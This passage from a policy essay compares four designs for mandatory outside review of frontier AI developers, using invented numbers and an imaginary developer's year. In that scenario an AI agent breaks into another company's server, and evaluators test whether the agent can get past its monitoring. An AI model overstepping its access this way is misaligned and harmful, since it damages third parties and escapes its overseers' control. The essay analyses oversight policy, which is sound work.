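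Hadfield and Clark also argue that how much risk the public should bear for faster progress is a political question, and they call it a "democratic deficit" when private organizations answer it for everyone. Two companies that negotiate the scope of a review have no obvious right to decide which dangers to the public matter. This argument also counts against some mandates, because the Illinois auditor will check developers against thresholds the developers choose themselves.

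Government can intervene in frontier AI even without a statute requiring reviews. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Anthropic had to temporarily cut off access to its latest models in June 2026 because the Commerce Department invoked export controls. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who find this sort of intervention less transparent and less stable than ordinary regulation. The paper calls for a new expert agency instead. A developer might reasonably prefer a review with known rules to informal pressure from the White House.

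The public seems to favor a legal requirement. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) cites a survey in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced models. California's governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require developers to host embedded evaluators.

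### Capture, narrow scope and government reviewers

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, favors outside assessment but is concerned about how lawmakers might design it. According to Broadband Breakfast, a September 2026 CDT paper co-written by Miranda Bogen warns of capture, in which the industry gains control over the people who are supposed to check it, and of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford to follow but new competitors can't.

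The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* makes the second complaint much more forcefully. It attacks an op-ed in which Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, two former White House advisers, urged Congress to mandate audits by expert bodies under government oversight. It notes that Buchanan advises Anthropic, and says the cost of audits would crush a start-up of seven engineers. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act would require that start-up to be audited. Illinois's revenue threshold is high enough that a $1 million audit would cost any covered company less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

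Delay could be a bigger barrier than the fee. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter, describes a hypothetical bridge inspection system with three qualified firms and a nine-month wait. OpenAI and Anthropic already know the few experienced evaluators, while a new competitor might join the back of the queue. A mandate should therefore give every covered developer a fair place in line, and perhaps provisional approval if the developer can't get a reviewer through no fault of its own.

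CDT's paper also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. An Illinois auditor could find that a developer guards carefully against biological weapons but not address whether its model treats disabled job applicants unfairly. Both subjects deserve review, but they need different skills. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also says that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. A small team of biosecurity experts asked to cover civil rights as well would probably review both poorly, so lawmakers would do better to commission separate reviews.

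Bogen also says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". This criticism would apply both to a legal mandate that requires only an audit and to a contract that lets the evaluator publish but gives nobody the power to act on the findings.

Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that private evaluators can do enough, whether reviews rest on law or agreement. According to MeriTalk, he thinks they can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. His argument is strong for weapons risks, because a private biologist or physicist may not know which details of a model's answer are secret and which are already in textbooks. It is weaker for company practices, since the National Security Agency has no special insight into whether a developer's managers listen to their safety staff.

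Government reviewers may also lack capacity. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy a model if the government didn't finish its review on time, so an understaffed agency could approve models by default. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law worries that only people with enough computing power can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. An earlier House draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal AI testing center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would pay for a lot of classified testing, but probably not also for a permanent team inside every frontier developer. It seems sensible for officials to test what only they can test and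 leave much of the rest to outsiders.

### An example with invented numbers

The case for each side depends partly on how many problems its reviews would find. As an invented example, suppose three of ten frontier developers have a serious weakness in their safeguards. A strong reviewer who examines one of those three has an 80% chance of finding the weakness, and a lenient reviewer has a 30% chance.

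When review is voluntary, two of the three weak developers decline the strong reviewer, who then finds 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 weaknesses on average. If the law makes all ten developers accept a review, the average is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 with the lenient reviewer and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 with the strong one.

In this example, a bad mandate does slightly better than good voluntary reviews, and a good mandate does three times as well. But the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 is small, and a modest change in the assumptions would reverse it.

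| Assumption | Voluntary, strong reviewer | Mandatory, lenient reviewer | Mandatory, strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Only one of the three weak developers declines | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| All three decline | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| The lenient reviewer finds only 20% of weaknesses | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Trust matters: the strong reviewer finds 95% when invited and 60% when imposed | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
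| The strong reviewer has time for four developers, picked at random; under the strong mandate, the lenient one reviews the other six | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Counting weaknesses fixed, if developers fix 90% of what invited reviewers find and 50% of what imposed ones find | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

A lenient mandate finds more weaknesses than voluntary review only when *l* is greater than *ps*, where *l* is the lenient reviewer's chance of finding a weakness, *p* is the share of weak developers that accept a voluntary review, and *s* is the strong reviewer's chance of finding a weakness. This is because the mandate finds 3*l* weaknesses and voluntary review finds 3*ps*. With the original numbers, *ps* is about 27%.

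Real reviewers can easily fall below that. In Gujarat, auditors chosen by the plants they audited reported only about one in eight violations of the limit on airborne particles. A legislature that orders reviews but lets them become that lenient could get worse results than one that leaves developers and evaluators alone.

The shortage of reviewers hurts voluntary review as well as the strong mandate. In the example, eight developers volunteer, and a reviewer with time for only four has an even chance of including the weak one.

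A law can also add to voluntary reviews. Suppose the lenient reviewer examines everyone and the strong reviewer still examines those who volunteer. If the two reviewers' chances of missing a weakness are independent, both miss it at the weak developer that volunteers with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so at least one finds it 86% of the time. The lenient reviewer finds another 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average at the two weak developers that declined. The expected total is 1.46, well above what either approach finds alone. But if developers treat the compulsory audit as a substitute and stop inviting the strong reviewer, the total falls to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A statute could reduce this risk by giving developers credit for a voluntary review that is at least as deep as the compulsory one.

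The example assumes that all weaknesses are equally serious and leaves out false alarms, which can waste a developer's time and make it distrust later findings. It also doesn't cover how a law would get strong reviewers into the companies, and the possible combinations differ most on that point.

### One year at an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer starts its largest training run in February. In May it lets the new model work as an agent on the developer's systems. In August the developer discovers that the agent has broken into another company's server. In September a reviewer asks for the agent's logs from June, and the developer refuses. The four combinations below would handle these events quite differently.

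### A legal duty to hire a reviewer from a licensed list

Under the first combination, the law requires a review, officials license the reviewers, and the developer chooses and pays one of them. The FRONTIER Act would do this for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X. The Commerce Department would license the reviewers, who would assess these developers continually. Unlike the Illinois auditor, they would also judge whether the developer's safety framework would adequately control catastrophic risk if followed.

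The reviewer would need to know about the training run in February, but a statute that required only a yearly audit would not involve the reviewer until months later. With ongoing assessment, the reviewer could check the security plan before the run began and the agent's permissions before May.

The same reviewer would investigate the August break-in. If it had approved the developer's monitoring in June, it would have a reason to call the failure unforeseeable. In September, the reviewer could take the refused request to the licensing office. But the developer could hire someone else from the list the next year, and the reviewer would know this when deciding how hard to press the developer.

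Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks a market in which AI developers choose their own reviewers would fail. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he describes how banks bought ratings for packages of loans before the 2008 crash. If one agency doubted that a package deserved the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately. Scholl is criticizing Fathom's proposal for voluntary certification, but developers would have the same incentive to choose an easy reviewer if the review were compulsory.

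Licensing can weaken this incentive if officials are willing to revoke licenses and someone checks the reviewers' work, as the PCAOB does for audit firms. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, examine the market's capacity and independence every year. But if only three firms have licenses, revoking one could leave several developers without a reviewer, so officials may hesitate. Scholl points out that governments have been reluctant to let a big accounting firm fail.

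### Reviewers assigned and paid from a common fund

Under a common fund, developers would no longer choose their reviewers or pay them directly. All covered developers would pay a levy, and an independent body would use the money to hire a suitable reviewer for each job. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small and therefore at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate.

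In the imaginary year, the developer would notify the fund in February and receive a team that understood training. The fund could send people experienced in monitoring before the agent started work in May. After the break-in, it could assign an investigator who had not worked on the earlier reviews. In September, that investigator could report the refusal directly to a regulator because they would have no contract with the developer to lose.

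Scholl objects that random assignment, which some reformers wanted for credit ratings, would also remove the reward for doing better work. If every licensed reviewer gets the same number of jobs, none has much financial reason to invent a better test. This is a good objection to a pure lottery, but the fund could instead give more work to reviewers whose findings held up when a second team repeated their tests. They would then compete for the fund's approval by being accurate, rather than for the developer's approval, as they do under the previous combination.

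The people who run the fund would have a lot of power, so the industry would try hard to influence who was chosen. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body could run a common fund, but if developers dominated its board, they would regain as a group the choice of reviewer that each had lost to the fund.

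A developer would also need a limited right to object to an assigned reviewer, for example one whose staff had just left a rival. If the developer could object without giving reasons, it could keep objecting until it got a lenient reviewer.

### Standing access with a regulator behind it

In the third combination, developers and evaluators negotiate long-term access, and a regulator can order a review if an arrangement is missing or isn't working. Charnock and colleagues recommend much of the negotiated part. Under their proposal, evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer would make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. British financial regulators can already order reviews of the firms they supervise, under their section 166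 power.

This arrangement works well for the early part of the year. The evaluators would already be inside the company in February, could try to get past the agent's monitoring in May, and could start investigating the break-in the day the developer discovered it.

In September the developer would have to explain its refusal to hand over the logs. The evaluators could take the matter to the responsible employee, then to the board, and finally to the regulator, which could order a separate review by someone it chose. Most developers would probably rather give the logs to evaluators they know than deal with an unfamiliar reviewer who has wider powers.

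An evaluator may still hesitate to report a developer that can end its access. The law could require evaluators to tell the regulator about a serious refusal within, say, five days. Because the evaluator would have no choice, the developer would have less reason to see the report as disloyal.

This combination depends on the regulator being willing to use its power. If it never orders a review, developers lose nothing by refusing standing access, and two of the three weak developers in the numerical example would again escape review. The regulator must therefore be able to order a review without first proving that anything is wrong. The European Commission has such a power under Article 92, although it can't yet rely on a network of evaluators with standing access.

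Using the power selectively would suit a market with few reviewers, because the regulator could send its experts only to developers that have no adequate agreement.

### Certification that earns legal protection

Hadfield and Clark first proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate. In their model, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch. The regulator writes detailed rules, develops monitoring technology and, if the government authorizes it, can collect fines.

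Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the licensed regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because each would have to meet the government's goals to keep its license. Officials would audit the results and could suspend or revoke a license. They might also limit how much of the industry one regulator could serve, so that companies could always switch to another.

Fathom has promoted a voluntary version. As Scholl describes it, developers that opt in must be certified by a licensed organization and in return receive partial protection from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 would have offered such protection. In Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, Hadfield and Freedman presented the bill as a way to create a "race to the top" in safety standards. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites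 Hadfield and Clark's work as one of its largest inspirations and would also have private bodies write standards and audit companies.

Suppose the imaginary developer opts in and has a certificate by January. Its certifier could require notice of the training run in February and check the agent's permissions in May. In August the server's owner sues. The early version of SB 813 offered protection against claims for injuries. If a new statute extended that protection to claims for other losses, the owner would have to prove that the developer had been careless.

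The scheme would work best in a case like the refused request in September. The certifier could suspend the certificate, and the developer would have a strong reason to hand over the logs because it would risk losing its legal protection in the middle of a lawsuit. The threat wouldn't work if the developer could get a new certificate from a more relaxed organization the following week. In Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version, the private regulator might also be able to fine the developer, and the developer couldn't leave the system.

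The government would probably struggle to measure the outcome that matters most, which is whether licensed regulators prevent catastrophes. If a licensed regulator of self-driving cars lets through too many accidents, officials will see it in the accident figures within months. But a certifier whose clients together run a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe would have about an 82% chance of seeing none in ten years. Officials could look at near misses, or hide flaws in test models to see whether certifiers find them, but these are only partial substitutes. The agenda of Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, includes the criticism that such schemes are limited in dealing with catastrophic risk.

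The voluntary version also lets the riskiest developer stay out. Fear of lawsuits may persuade it to join, but a company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit over a disaster that large deters it less than the size of the harm would suggest. If the developer does join and the certifier makes a mistake, victims who can no longer win their case bear part of the cost.

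Supporters of the market approach concede that government has a role. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, write that private governance cannot do everything government can. Fathom (2026) also wants the FRONTIER Act to let officials push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Costs and what a statute would need

All four combinations need some of the same provisions. The statute must define which developers it covers and give reviewers access to records, models and staff. It must also make developers preserve disputed evidence, name an official who can settle disputes within days, and protect employees who speak to reviewers. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

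The table lists what each combination needs beyond that. The dollar figures are rough calculations that apply Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates to ten developers.

| Combination | Likely yearly cost | What its statute must also contain |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed list | $10 million or more for ten audits at the second assurance level, plus a licensing office | Criteria for granting and revoking licenses; checks on reviewers' work; triggers for large training runs and incidents; a public explanation when a developer changes reviewer |
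| Common fund | The same audits, about $2 million more to repeat a fifth of the work, and the fund's own staff | A levy developers can't withhold; a board the industry doesn't control; assignment based on skill and past accuracy; narrow grounds for objecting to a reviewer |
| Standing access with a regulator in reserve | Several million dollars per developer, so perhaps $30 million to $50 million, plus a small expert regulator | Power to order a review without proof of a breach, choose the reviewer and charge the developer; daily fines for refusing; a duty on evaluators to report serious refusals |
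| Certification with legal protection | The certifiers' fees, officials who can judge the certifiers, and losses that victims can't recover | Measurable public goals; limits on the protection; loss of protection for hiding evidence; a bar on switching certifiers during a dispute |

Even $50 million a year would be a small expense for ten frontier developers. Finding enough evaluators would be harder. If each review used six people for four months, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI, ten reviews a year would need 20 full-time evaluators. Keeping six at each developer all year would need 60. A government could start with standing access at the three largest developers, which would need 18, and set a firm date by which the others must accept reviews too.
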